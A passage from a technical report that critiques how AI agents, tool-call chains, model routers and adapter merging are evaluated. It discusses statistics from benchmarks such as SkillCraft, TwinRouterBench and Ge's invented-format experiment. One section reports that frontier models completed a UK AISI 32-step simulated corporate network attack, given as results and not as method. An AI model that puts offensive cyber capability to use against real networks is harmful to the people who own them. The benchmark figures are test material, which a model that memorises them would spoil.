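Choi and colleagues also compared accuracy with the number of calls a model made. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B became much less accurate as the number of calls rose. GPT-5 stayed near 100%, but the data for it don't include long series of calls because it often solved the problem directly instead. Choi and colleagues caution that GPT-5 might not stay accurate if it had to make them.

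Measured accuracy on long chains is subject to a selection effect, because the model chooses which questions get a long chain and those questions aren't a representative sample. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with an intended chain of eight calls. The model makes all eight calls on five questions and gets those five right, but answers the other 95 directly. Its measured accuracy on long chains is 100%. If the tester had forced it to use the full chain on every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 5% to 100%, because the test didn't try the chain on the other 95.

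Selection can also make a model look worse at long chains than it is. Agents often make extra calls after something has gone wrong, so the longest runs will include many that were already failing. In RecToolBench, for instance, the Llama models often repeated identical calls.

Testers can avoid both distortions by grouping runs according to how many calls the task needs, which they decide in advance, and by building tasks that the agent can't solve without them. ToolMATH has such a count, based on the steps in each worked solution. For GPT-4o-mini, it gives these accuracies:

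| Steps needed | With the intended tools | With no tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 4 | 83% | 86% |
| 6 | 60% | 45% |
| 8 or more | 43% | 14% |

Accuracy falls with the number of steps even when there are no tools, so the longer questions must also involve harder mathematics. The tools seem to help most on the longest questions, but the evidence is weak. The scores for eight or more steps are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven questions were this long. The difference between 43% and 14% would then come from two questions. A chain of linked accounts, as in the refund task, is a better test of length because the extra steps are no harder than the others.

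### Saving a chain and building on it

An agent that completes a chain can save it as a program and later call that program as a single tool. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) calls these programs "Skills", but this report uses "routines" because "skill" has other meanings. The *SkillCraft* benchmark has 126 tasks in 21 families. Each task repeats similar work for three to five items, such as code repositories or dog breeds, and needs three to five tool calls per item.

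Saving routines raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 87% to 90% and GLM-4.7's from 72% to 86%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking's stayed at 44%. On the tasks GPT-5.2 completed both with and without routines, it used 79% fewer tokens with them.

Chen, Gai and colleagues tested whether routines carry over to new work by giving agents routines saved on tasks of a different difficulty. With routines from easier tasks in the same family, Gemini 3 Pro solved 19 of the 21 hard tasks, up from 16. With routines from hard tasks it solved all 21, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because each family has only one hard task, so the agent was reusing routines it had written for that same task.

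Letting routines call other routines lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 90% to 79%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate stayed at 96%, but its token use rose from 0.40 million to about 0.63 million per task. The 126 tasks are variations on 21 families, so the drop for GPT-5.2 is less certain than it would be with 126 unrelated tasks.

Chen, Gai and colleagues identify three causes of failure in nested routines:

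- **Compounding failures:** a routine depends on every routine below it, so the chance that all of them work falls quickly with depth.
- **Latent bugs:** a routine saved early can contain an error that appears only with unusual inputs, and the error then affects everything built on that routine.
- **Debugging overhead:** tracing a failure through several levels can take more work than making the original calls again.

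One example involves an encyclopedia of dog breeds. The lowest routine fetched a breed's profile but left the temperament blank for some rare breeds. The next routine crashed when it tried to split the blank temperament into words, which made the top routine fail. SkillCraft checks a routine's output, but its example of a rejected output has more than half of the fields empty or unknown. A profile missing only the temperament would pass such a check.

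Individual routines ran successfully 95% to 99% of the time when nested, but even rare failures can compound into a lower overall success rate. Suppose a top routine calls five others and each of those calls five more, for 31 executions in total. If each execution succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the rest, and nothing repairs a failure, all 31 succeed only 53% of the time. A routine can also run without an error and return incomplete data, as the dog-breed profile did. Testers should therefore try each routine on unusual inputs before other routines depend on it, and compare nested routines with unnested ones on the same tasks.

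### Average progress and full completion

For long chains, counting completed steps gives a very different score from counting completed chains. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours to finish. Over ten attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average but completed all 32 in only three attempts.

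The attempts completed 69% of the steps on average, but three of the ten (30%) completed every step. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each.

An agent that gets stuck may never reach the later steps, so the steps it misses aren't separate failures, and the 69% isn't a success rate for each step. If every step independently succeeded 69% of the time, an agent would complete all 32 only about seven times in a million.

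Average progress and the full completion rate can't be calculated from each other. A system that completes all 32 steps in half of its attempts and none in the rest averages 16 steps, the same as a system that always stops after step 16, but their full completion rates are 50% and 0%. Average progress is useful for comparing systems that never finish, because it can show improvement while the full completion rate stays at zero. If only the final outcome matters, the full completion rate is the right score.

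In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI result of two in ten for GPT-5.5.

Ten attempts are too few to measure such differences well. Six successes in ten attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%, and Fisher's exact test comparing six in ten with three in ten gives a p-value of 0.37. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence that it had improved because no model had completed that simulation before. AISI used up to 100 million tokens in these simulations and expects a larger budget to improve performance further, so the completion rates may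 understate what the models can do.

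## Testing routers in the middle of a task

A router adds another way for a chain of tool calls to fail, because it can give a step to a model whose output looks right but causes an error later. In the revenue example, suppose the router gives the file search to a cheap model, which requests only the number from the search tool. A test built from single questions would score this choice as good because the model found the revenue figure. But the comment with the unit never enters the prefix, so the large model's program later prints 82.

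The router also bases its next choice on a prefix that contains the cheap model's work, and this prefix may differ from the one-shot prompts in the router's training data.

### What tests on single questions have found

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten routing methods using about 390,000 answers collected from 33 models on 21 datasets. Since the answers already exist, scoring a router only requires looking up the answer of the model it picks. The points of comparison include the single model with the best average score and an oracle that, for each question, picks a model that answered correctly, if any did.

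With a pool of 20 small models, the leading methods scored almost the same as each other and close to a simple table that sends each dataset to the model that did best on it. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the routers' gain comes from recognising broad subjects, such as mathematics or code. Consistent with this, giving the routers a much weaker program for representing the text of each question made little difference.

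GPT-5 was the best of the 13 flagship models. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several routers didn't beat it. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from its own pool of models, which users can't change.

Every router scored far below the oracle. On the 410 questions that at most three of the small models answered correctly, two of the leading methods were right less than a quarter of the time. Some of this gap comes from lucky guesses, which no router could exploit. If 20 models guess independently on a question with four options, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one is right, and the oracle is then scored as correct. Real models don't guess independently, so the effect is smaller in practice, but any oracle built from one answer per model includes some lucky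 answers.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, reduced this problem by running everything twice. (This is not the Lee who studied the Toolathlon runs.) Fourteen models answered 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. With identical settings, 5.37% of the 4,116 results changed between the two runs. Counting only answers that were right both times gives these totals:

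| Method of choosing a model | Correct answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
| One fixed model for each type of task | 266 |
| One fixed model for each type of task in each language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

A table with seven entries therefore closed 21 questions of the 29-question gap between the best model and the oracle. Adding language left a gap of only six questions for a router that examines each question to close.

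The figure of 21 is probably too high, because Lee chose the table's entries and scored them on the same questions. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, so the table may partly reflect the datasets' formats. Still, such a table takes almost no effort to build, so a router is only worth using if it can beat one.

Seven of the eight questions that the task-type table failed to recover were coding questions. Agents also make many model calls for a single coding request. A task-type table would send all of those calls to the same model, so it can't show whether some of them could go to a cheaper one.

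### When the best model for one step depends on another

In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when different models handle different parts of a job. They used 199 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. A planner received each question and could pass work to a solver that had search tools. They tried nine models in each role, for 81 pairs.

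The best of the 81 pairs, with 74.3% accuracy, used the cheapest model, Ministral 3 8B, as planner and Claude Opus 4.6 as solver. Choosing the strongest model for each role separately would have put Opus in both, and that pair had 31.7% accuracy, one of the worst results. As planner, Opus tended to answer from memory instead of passing the question on, and in seven of its nine pairings the solver never ran.

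Better instructions, such as requiring the planner to use the solver, might have prevented this, so the result doesn't show that strong models make bad planners. Hua and colleagues also kept the same pair for a whole run, whereas a router that chooses again at each call could change it partway through. The effect also depended on the task. In a mathematics test where one model answered and another criticised, the choice of critic changed accuracy by at most 2.9 points when Opus gave the answers.

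### The cheapest sufficient tier

TwinRouterBench, by Yang and colleagues, tests routers at individual steps. It sorts 11 models into four tiers by cost and capability: low, mid, mid-high and high. The right answer for a step is the cheapest sufficient tier:

t*ᵢ = the lowest tier t that contains a model m with Vᵢ(m; xᵢ) = 1

Here xᵢ is the prefix before step i, and Vᵢ(m; xᵢ) is 1 if model m handles the step well enough given that prefix. A "low" label on step 5 therefore means that a low-tier model is enough after those particular four steps, but the cheapest route through the whole task may use a different tier there.

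The offline part of the benchmark has 970 labelled prefixes from 520 tasks. At most 81 of these tasks have more than one routed step, though they supply more than half of the prefixes. The other tasks are single calls, such as summarising a meeting, and are of little use for testing path dependence.

The difficult steps are concentrated in 40 code-repair tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Half of the 336 steps in these tasks need the high tier, and 28% need only the low tier. Of the steps in all other tasks, 94% need only the low tier. Knowing the type of the next step isn't enough to route it. Of the 88 steps that write a change to code or configuration, 39 need only the low tier and 39 need the high tier.

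### How the search builds the labels

Nobody can look inside a step and read off whether a model handled it well enough. Yang and colleagues infer this from whether the whole task still succeeds:

1. Run the task with a strong model, and discard it if the run fails.
2. Ask Claude Opus 4.6 for a hint about each step: whether a cheaper model might manage it, and the lowest tier worth trying.
3. Begin with the first step. Give it to a model from the hinted tier, give all later steps to the strong model, and run the task to the end.
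4. Accept the cheaper tier if the task succeeds with no more model calls than before. Otherwise try the next tier up. If no cheaper tier works, label the step "high".
5. Move to the next step and repeat, keeping the tiers already accepted for earlier steps.

Accepted tiers stay in place, so each later test uses a prefix that contains the cheaper models' actual output. In the revenue example, the search would test the conversion after the cheap model's file search, not the large model's.

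With four tiers and ten steps, testing each tier once at each step takes about 4 × 10 = 40 trials, compared with 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 for testing every combination. The strong run already covers the high tier, so at most 30 tier tests remain. Each of the three lower tiers contains three models, though, so the search could need up to 90 runs.

Testing several models per tier matters because one model's failure doesn't show that the whole tier is inadequate. In a check on the last steps of code-repair tasks, testing one model per tier found 15 of the 33 labels that could have been lower, and testing three found 28.

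A tier with three models also has three chances to pass a step by luck. If each model independently has a 40% chance of handling a step, at least one of them succeeds 78% of the time. A live router has to choose one model, and it may not choose the one that passed. Yang and colleagues also reran five prefixes three times each with a model from the labelled tier. The code-repair task succeeded every time, but the other four each failed once. A label therefore shows that at least one model in the tier has succeeded, but not that every model in it will do so reliably.

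As a final check, a reviewer judged whether the labels on 64 steps could each go one tier lower. The reviewer thought 63 could not, and Yang and colleagues lowered the other one. This is good evidence that few labels are too high, but it doesn't show whether any are too low, because the reviewer wasn't asked about that. The reviewer also judged by reading the steps instead of running the tasks.

### Four offline scores

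Yang and colleagues score a router's choices against the labels in four ways:

- **RowPass** is the share of steps where the router chose the labelled tier or a higher one.
- **RowExact** is the share where it chose exactly the labelled tier.
- **TrajPass** is the share of tasks in which every step passed.
- **CostSave** is the saving compared with using the high tier throughout. For a failed task, it counts the router's spending as a loss, because the user has paid for a useless run and still needs a strong one.

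Suppose the revenue task's steps are labeled low for the search, low for the conversion, high for the program and low for the final report. Suppose also that a call costs 10 cents in the high tier and 1 cent in any other. For the four steps, Router A chooses low, mid, mid-high and low, and Router B chooses low, high, high and low.

| Score | Router A | Router B | Always high |
|---|---|---|---|
| RowPass | 75% | 100% | 100% |
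| RowExact | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| TrajPass | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CostSave | −10% | 45% | 0% |
| Average | 29% | 80% | 56% |

Router A got three of the four steps right, but its one mistake made the task fail. It spent 4 cents, and the strong run needed to repair the mistake cost another 40 cents, so the user paid 10% more than without a router. Router B wasted money on the conversion but still saved the user 45%.

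The benchmark's results show the same contrast between steps and tasks. ClawRouter, which follows fixed rules, passed 81% of all steps but, according to the labels, failed 38 of the 40 code-repair tasks. Using a strong model as the router didn't help. With one prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the high tier for only 7 of 147 code-repair steps that needed it.

The average of the four scores is less informative, because always choosing the high tier earns 54.4, more than ClawRouter's 52.8, while saving nothing. The rule for failed tasks also affects the ranking. Under the published rule, a router that copies the label of the most similar known prefix saves more than ClawRouter, but ClawRouter is ahead under each of the four alternative rules that Yang and colleagues tried.

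### Live results on 100 software tasks

In the live part of the benchmark, an agent tries to fix a real software issue, and the router chooses a model before every call. The agent succeeds if its fix passes the issue's official tests. The bill is the cost of the calls plus 60 cents for each unsolved task.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost of calls | Bill with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UncommonRoute, trained on the labels | 75 | $25.66 | $40.66 |
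| SR-KNN (similar prefixes) | 75 | $55.61 | $70.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no router | 74 | $54.73 | $70.33 |
| UncommonRoute, fixed rules | 73 | $172.56 | $188.76 |

The trained router is a simple statistical classifier that uses the latest user request and a few facts about the conversation, such as the number of messages. It solved about as many tasks as Opus alone and cost 53% less.

The saving is large, but the evidence that quality stayed the same is weaker. If the results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between 75 and 74 solved tasks would run from about −11 to +13 points. All methods ran on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could narrow the interval. The tasks come from only two Python projects, 82 from Django and 18 from Astropy, and aren't a random sample of the benchmark.

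A more serious gap is that Opus, the most expensive model in the pool, was the only one tested without a router. A cheaper model working alone might have solved nearly as many tasks for less than $25.66. This comparison matters because several routers in Li and colleagues' tests on single questions did no better than one well-chosen model.

The live results also raise doubts about the offline scores. According to the labels, the rule-based version of UncommonRoute should fail 39 of 40 code-repair tasks, yet it solved 73 of 100 live. The two sets contain different tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It is more likely that any cheaper choice that needs an extra call counts as wrong under the labels, whereas a live agent can make the extra call and recover.

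The offline scores predicted costs better. They showed the rule-based router losing money on code repair, and in the live test that router cost three times as much as Opus alone. Caching is probably one reason, because providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, and switching models loses that discount. In one 13-step task that Yang and colleagues priced, the same call to the high tier cost about 1 cent in an all-high run and 3.7 cents right after a switch from a cheaper tier. Earlier routing choices can therefore make a step more expensive even when its result is the same.

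### Where the labels can mislead

Every label comes from a task that a strong model solved, so always choosing the high tier automatically gets a TrajPass of 100%, whereas Opus solved 74% of the live tasks. The labels also leave out tasks that the strong model fails but another model could solve, so a router can't get credit in the offline scores for choosing the other model.

The search can also misjudge steps that interact. Yang and colleagues note that two downgrades might each work alone but fail together. Because the search keeps each accepted downgrade in place, it would accept the earlier one and then find that the later step needs a stronger model. Suppose a cheap model could handle either the file search or the program, but not both. The search would downgrade the file search and label the program "high", even if the opposite choice saved more money. It would also miss two downgrades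 that work only together. Hua and colleagues tried a similar search that changes one role at a time. On HotpotQA, it found the best pair in only 52% of trials.

TrajPass scoring has a related problem. It counts any tier at or above the label as safe, but choosing a higher tier at one step changes the prefix for the next, and nobody has tested the next label with that new prefix. The higher tier may not be safe, because replacing the weakest model with the strongest in Hua and colleagues' planner made the whole system much worse.

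Success without extra calls is only a proxy for a correct step. A cheap model might write a faulty patch that the strong model corrects during a call it would have made anyway. The search would then label the cheap model sufficient, even though the task depended on the strong model's repair. The test also fails a cheap model that does the step well but needs one more call.

Finally, the labels apply only to one pool of models and one harness. Yang and colleagues say that changing either creates a new version of the benchmark. Their live test already differs slightly from the labelled setup, because its mid-tier model is MiniMax M2.7 and the labelled pool contains M2.5.

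### When offline scores are enough

Offline scoring takes milliseconds and needs no model calls, so it suits early development. It can narrow a long list of candidate routers, show whether an update changed a router's choices, and roughly estimate cost. Testers should be wary of rejecting a router on its TrajPass alone, given the 73 tasks that the rule-based router solved.

Evaluators need live runs to support any claim about how often the system succeeds, and whenever the models, their prices or the harness change. Live runs also matter when a step can do lasting damage, because a label records only that the task eventually succeeded. An agent might delete the wrong file, restore it, and still have its run labeled a success.

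A live comparison should run the same tasks with:

- the router
- the strongest model alone
- the best cheaper model alone
- a fixed table that assigns a model to each type of task
- a random router that uses each model as often as the real one does

It is easy to forget to compare the router with a random one. If the random router does as well, the saving comes from the mix of models rather than from choosing when to use each one.

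These comparisons don't show whether using a cheap model at one step harms later steps. To measure this, testers can stop a run just before that step and continue it many times from the same point, half with the cheap model and half with the strong one. All later steps use the same model in both groups, so a difference in final success comes from the state in which the cheap model left the task. The same test works for a router that chooses between adapters.

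Testers need about 1,250 independent tasks per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 75% to 70%, though comparing results task by task can reduce the number. A company that would accept a five-point loss to halve its costs may not need that precision, but 100 tasks would not be enough to show that the two systems are equally good.

### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI released one of the most widely used routers with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its online system card, *GPT-5*, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

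OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* organises its tests by model, focusing mainly on the fast model and the reasoning model and putting evaluations of the others in an appendix. In describing these tests, OpenAI doesn't mention the complete system with the router choosing between models, although it claims in the same passage that "the GPT-5 system" outperforms earlier models. The results for each model aren't a substitute for results from ChatGPT as people used it.

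The models' separate failure rates don't even set limits on the failure rate of the combined system. Suppose half of all messages are legal questions and half are medical. One model fails on 10% of the legal questions and no medical ones, while the other fails on 10% of the medical questions and no legal ones. Each model fails 5% of the time overall. A perfect router would reduce failures to zero, but one that always chose wrongly would raise them to 10%. This is true even for single messages, and in a long conversation each model also has to continue from replies that the other wrote.

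OpenAI also trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Test results from launch week might therefore not have applied to the router a month later.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing another kind of routing, which could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a reasoning model partway through, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). The system decided whether to switch at each message. Testing it properly would require conversations that the default model had already begun, because the earlier replies could affect both when the switch happens and how well the new model responds.

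That December, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* dates the change to 11 December and reports that GPT-5.2 Instant became the default for these users. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025). The same press summary reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but hurt daily use of ChatGPT because people preferred faster answers. A router can thus send more questions to the stronger model and still make people use the product less, so a live test should record waiting time as well as accuracy.

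OpenAI then scheduled the GPT-5 Instant and Thinking models for removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after launch, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported. The system card's main results describe these models, and free users had already lost the router that chose between them.

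## Testing adapters that are merged or switched

When a router chooses between adapters, the model's weights change partway through a task while the conversation continues. Merging avoids this by adding every adapter's correction to the weights before the task starts. A skill that works with its own adapter can fail under either approach, so testers need to compare several ways of using the same adapters.

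### Seven configurations

| Configuration | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | Nothing | How often the task succeeds anyway |
| Each adapter fixed on | The base model | What the adapter adds, and what it damages |
| Adapters merged | Switching by a fixed rule | What combining the weights costs |
| One adapter trained on all the data | Adapters merged | Whether the skills need joint training |
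| Switching by a fixed rule | The best single adapter fixed on | Whether the task needs more than one adapter |
| Switching by the model | Switching by a fixed rule | How well the model chooses |
| Specialist called as a subagent | Switching by the model | Whether the specialist needs the full conversation |

The adapter trained on all the data should have about as many trainable parameters as the separate adapters combined. Otherwise, a difference in their results could come from adapter size.

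Each configuration also needs a test of general abilities, such as following instructions, ordinary programming and calling tools, because an adapter affects everything the model does while it is active. In a chain, the model has to read the request and format its calls, and getting worse at either can outweigh any gain in the special skill. Results for one configuration don't apply to another, because a merged adapter acts on every step and a switched one acts on only some.

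Shi and colleagues ran most of these configurations on eight research benchmarks, using adapters for planning, searching and writing. Their average scores were:

| Configuration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model with tools | 33.1% |
| Best of three merging methods | 35.7% |
| One adapter trained on all the data | 38.7% |
| Switching by the model | 43.2% |
| Switching in a fixed order | 45.5% |

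The single adapter had rank 128, equal to the three separate ranks combined, while the merged adapters were compressed to rank 64. This compression might explain part of their poor results, but not all, because when Shi and colleagues added the three corrections together without compressing them, the result still fitted each skill's validation texts less well than that skill's own adapter did.

The fixed order's lead over the model's own choices is less certain, since each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On GAIA, a benchmark of general tool use, the model's own choices scored 46.6% and the fixed order scored 40.8%, though on only 103 tasks.

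### Ge's test with two invented formats

Ge designed an experiment to find out whether skills from separate training runs work together in one chain. The task had to have five properties:

1. The base model lacks the skills, and examples in the prompt don't easily supply them.
2. The task has several stages that each need one skill, and a later stage can succeed only if the earlier one did.
3. Each stage is easy in itself, and the model can already do an equivalent version of it.
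4. Software can check the result.
5. The training data for the skills don't overlap.

The first property lets evaluators credit a success to the adapters. The third makes it unlikely that a failure is due to task difficulty, and the fifth prevents one adapter from learning the other's skill.

In Ge's task, the model translates a YAML file into either JSON or an invented format called Fauxjson, then writes a program in either Python or an invented language called Fauxthon to process the data. Fauxjson and Fauxthon are JSON and Python with their symbols or keywords swapped. For example, if { becomes }, } becomes a colon, and a colon becomes {, then {"employees": 50} turns into }"employees"{ 50:. The logic is the same, but what the model learned from ordinary JSON and Python now makes the task harder.

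Each of the four format pairings has 50 tasks, ten each of converting, counting, aggregating, sorting and grouping data. The model gets one YAML file per task, and its program must also work on nine files it wasn't given. A run passes only if the translated file is correct and the program gives the right result on all ten inputs.

Ge trained one adapter on 20,000 Fauxjson translations, another on 20,000 Fauxthon exercises, and a third on both sets. The fixed rule switches to the adapter that matches the type of file the model is writing. When the model makes the choice, it has a tool for selecting either adapter or neither, and one short example of how to use it. These are the tasks solved out of 50:

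| Configuration | JSON, Python | Fauxjson, Python | JSON, Fauxthon | Fauxjson, Fauxthon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Fauxjson adapter fixed on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fauxthon adapter fixed on | 19 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| One adapter trained on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist as subagent | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Switching by file type | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 |
| Switching by the model | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 |

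Ge also tested each skill alone, asking for a single block of code with no tools. The adapter trained on both skills did best, with 44 of 50 translations correct and 360 of 500 program tests passed. The Fauxjson adapter got 23 translations right, and the Fauxthon adapter passed 290 program tests. A team choosing by these scores would have picked the adapter trained on both skills, even though it solved none of the 200 chained tasks.

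Ge attributes this failure to forgetting. The transcripts show that the jointly trained adapter had lost its Python and JSON skills, and that it wrote Fauxthon code with correct syntax but the wrong meaning. That loss can't explain the last column, where the task needs neither Python nor JSON. The isolated score may also overstate the adapter's ability, because it counts single tests while a chain needs a program that passes all ten of its tests. If the 500 tests cover 50 programs, 360 passes could mean anywhere from 0 to 36 fully correct programs.

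The contrast is even sharper for the Fauxjson adapter. The model solved no tasks that pair Fauxjson with Python when this adapter was on throughout. It solved 37 when it chose its own adapters, and Ge found that it used the Fauxjson adapter to write the Python as well. The adapter can evidently write working Python, so the runs where it was always on probably failed at some other point, such as the opening turns or the tool calls. A tester could check this by letting the base model take the first few turns and then leaving the adapter on.

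Each of those 37 successes needed a correct translation, but the adapter got only 23 of 50 right in isolation. The isolated test therefore understated what the adapter could do in a chain, perhaps because there the model had up to 20 turns and could rewrite its file.

### Predicted and actual success on the hardest chain

To predict the results for Fauxjson with Fauxthon, Ge multiplied the success rates of the two chains that need only one invented format:

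Switching by file type: 18/50 × 30/50 = 22%, or about 11 tasks

Switching by the model: 37/50 × 30/50 = 44%, or about 22 tasks

The actual results were 8 and 4. The predictions are slightly too low because each of the easier chains includes an ordinary step, absent from the hardest chain, that can also fail. Dividing by the 45/50 success rate for JSON with Python corrects for this and gives about 12 and 25.

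The exact 95% interval for 8 successes in 50 runs is 7% to 29%. This fits the prediction, but also a chain that works half as often as predicted. For 4 successes in 50 runs, the interval is 2% to 19%, far below 44%, so the shortfall is too large to attribute to chance. These results don't show that the model chose worse than the rule, since Fisher's exact test comparing 4 successes with 8 gives a p-value of about 0.36.

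A likely explanation for the shortfall is that the model's shortcut stopped working, though this is inferred, because Ge doesn't report which adapter was on in the failed runs. The Fauxjson adapter can write Python, but it passed none of the 500 isolated Fauxthon tests. If the model keeps that adapter on while writing the program, a chain that needs Fauxthon will probably fail. Without the shortcut, the rule's 18 in 50 is a fairer estimate for the Fauxjson step, which lowers the prediction from 22 tasks to about 11. Evaluators could test this explanation by logging the active adapter at every file write, then rerunning the failed tasks with the correct switch forced.

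### An unexplained score for the base model

The base model passed 0 of 500 tests on isolated Fauxthon programs, as the first of the five properties requires. But it solved 22 of the 50 chains that pair JSON with Fauxthon, and Ge doesn't explain why. The chains' prompts might describe Fauxthon more fully, the extra turns might let the model fix its errors, or the checker might accept some ordinary Python.

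The explanation affects how much credit the Fauxthon adapter should be given. Switching raised the score on these chains from 22 to 30, a difference that chance could explain (p ≈ 0.16). The evidence that switching helps with Fauxjson is much stronger, since the base model solved no Fauxjson chains. Testers could run the saved programs through an interpreter that rejects ordinary Python, and repeat the isolated test with the same prompt and number of turns as the chain.

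### Subagents and the loss of general ability

The subagent setup uses the same specialists, but each one sees only a prompt that the main model writes for it. It solved 59 of the 200 tasks, fewer than the base model's 64. It also used a median of 36,731 output tokens per failed task, compared with 797 when the model switched its own adapters. The main model may have written poor prompts or mishandled what the specialists returned, but Ge doesn't separate these possible causes. Giving the specialists correct, human-written prompts would distinguish between them.

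Ge ran four general benchmarks on each configuration. Scores fell most on HumanEval+, a test of Python programming, where the jointly trained adapter scored 3.7% and the Fauxthon adapter 7.3%. When the model switched its own adapters, it scored close to the base model on all four benchmarks, losing a little by switching unnecessarily.

Switching adapters by file type matched the base model exactly on the general benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that the rule is harmless. Those benchmarks presumably include no tasks that require a Fauxjson or Fauxthon file, so the rule would never turn an adapter on. A harder test would measure the model on ordinary tasks after it had used an adapter in the same conversation.

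All of these results come from one base model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with thinking off), two adapters, one training seed and one attempt at each task. A second training run might produce a joint adapter that forgets less. The joint adapter also had the same rank as each specialist, so it had half as many trainable parameters as the pair. Ge didn't merge the two specialists' weights, so the experiment doesn't show how merging would compare with switching.

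### Merging when one answer needs two skills

Bohdal, Ozay and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models*, tested merging on tasks that need two skills in a single answer, such as summarising an English dialogue in Spanish. A phone could run a summarising adapter and then a translating one, but a merged adapter would need only one pass. The researchers, who work at Samsung, used three models with 1 to 1.6 billion parameters. A larger model judged whether each answer was acceptable:

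| Configuration | Summary, translated | Summary, new tone | Reply, translated | Reply, new tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two adapters | 0.3% | 2.7% | 12.8% | 41.9% |
| Best of eight merging methods | 17.2% | 6.3% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| One adapter, then the other | 72.9% | 34.3% | 69.8% | 45.8% |
| One adapter trained on the combined task | 49.9% | 16.1% | 65.7% | 47.1% |

Merged adapters usually did one of the two tasks and skipped the other. Merging worked only for replies in a new tone, where the base model already scored 33.7% without any adapter.

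The jointly trained adapter does much better here than in Ge's experiment, but the two adapters were trained on different kinds of data. Bohdal and colleagues used examples of the combined task, such as dialogues paired with Spanish summaries, while Ge used separate examples of each skill and none of a whole chain. Anyone reporting a result for "one adapter trained on all the data" should say which kind of data they used.

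The choice of score also matters. On translated summaries, using the adapters in turn scored 21.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and using one trained adapter scored 21.4. The judge, however, preferred the adapters in turn by 23 points.

Bohdal and colleagues propose a small trained correction on top of the averaged adapters, which raised the score for translated summaries from 0.3% to 65.2%. The same correction reached 63.2% without the merged adapters, so nearly all of the gain came from training on the combined task. A test of any method that trains something after merging should include a version with the original adapters removed.

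### Merging skills one at a time

*LatentSkill* (2026) describes a network that turns a written skill into an adapter, so the prompt no longer has to include the text. One of its tests uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, to combine the household skills of examining an object under a lamp and picking up and placing objects. Of 31 lamp tasks, the model solved 21 with the lamp adapter alone, 20 with a direct sum of the two adapters, and 25 with a merge that split the skill texts into parts and added the parts common to both skills only once.

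The careful merge solved four new tasks and lost none of the original 21. If neither method were better, chance would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, 12.5% of the time. All 31 tasks were lamp tasks, so the results show only whether adding a second skill harms or helps the first, not whether the merged adapter could complete a chain that needs both.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, add up to six skills to one model in turn. (This is a different Li from the one behind LLMRouterBench.) Their method, READ, stacks the adapters' matrices and puts a small matrix G between them:

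ΔW = B_stack G A_stack

If G is the identity matrix, the adapters are simply summed. With other values, one adapter's output directions can respond to another's input directions. To add a skill, READ trains only the part of G that lets the new skill use the older skills' inputs. The part that would let the new skill's inputs change what the older adapters contribute is fixed at zero.

This protects each older adapter's term in the sum, but the layer's output also includes the new skill's term for every input, including inputs for the older tasks, so scores on those tasks can still fall. Li and colleagues required that these scores drop by no more than 2 points on average and no more than 5 on any one task. They also required READ to learn the new skill reasonably well. It met all their criteria in 72 of 92 additions.

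The evaluation covered 32 final models across two base models, four groups of tasks, two seeds and two orders. READ beat the best of 14 merging methods in 24 cases and averaged 0.774 against 0.702. But each time READ adds a skill, it trains on examples from every task so far, while methods such as TIES and DARE need no data, so some of its lead may come from the extra training. Versions of READ that changed the direction of the links or the form of the matrices all scored within 0.017 of one another, so the rule in the paper's title doesn't seem to account for much of the average gain.

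Li and colleagues scored each skill separately on tasks with short, fixed answers, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested open-ended generation. Their results are evidence that a merged model can keep several skills, but they don't show whether it can use them in sequence.

### Scale and order

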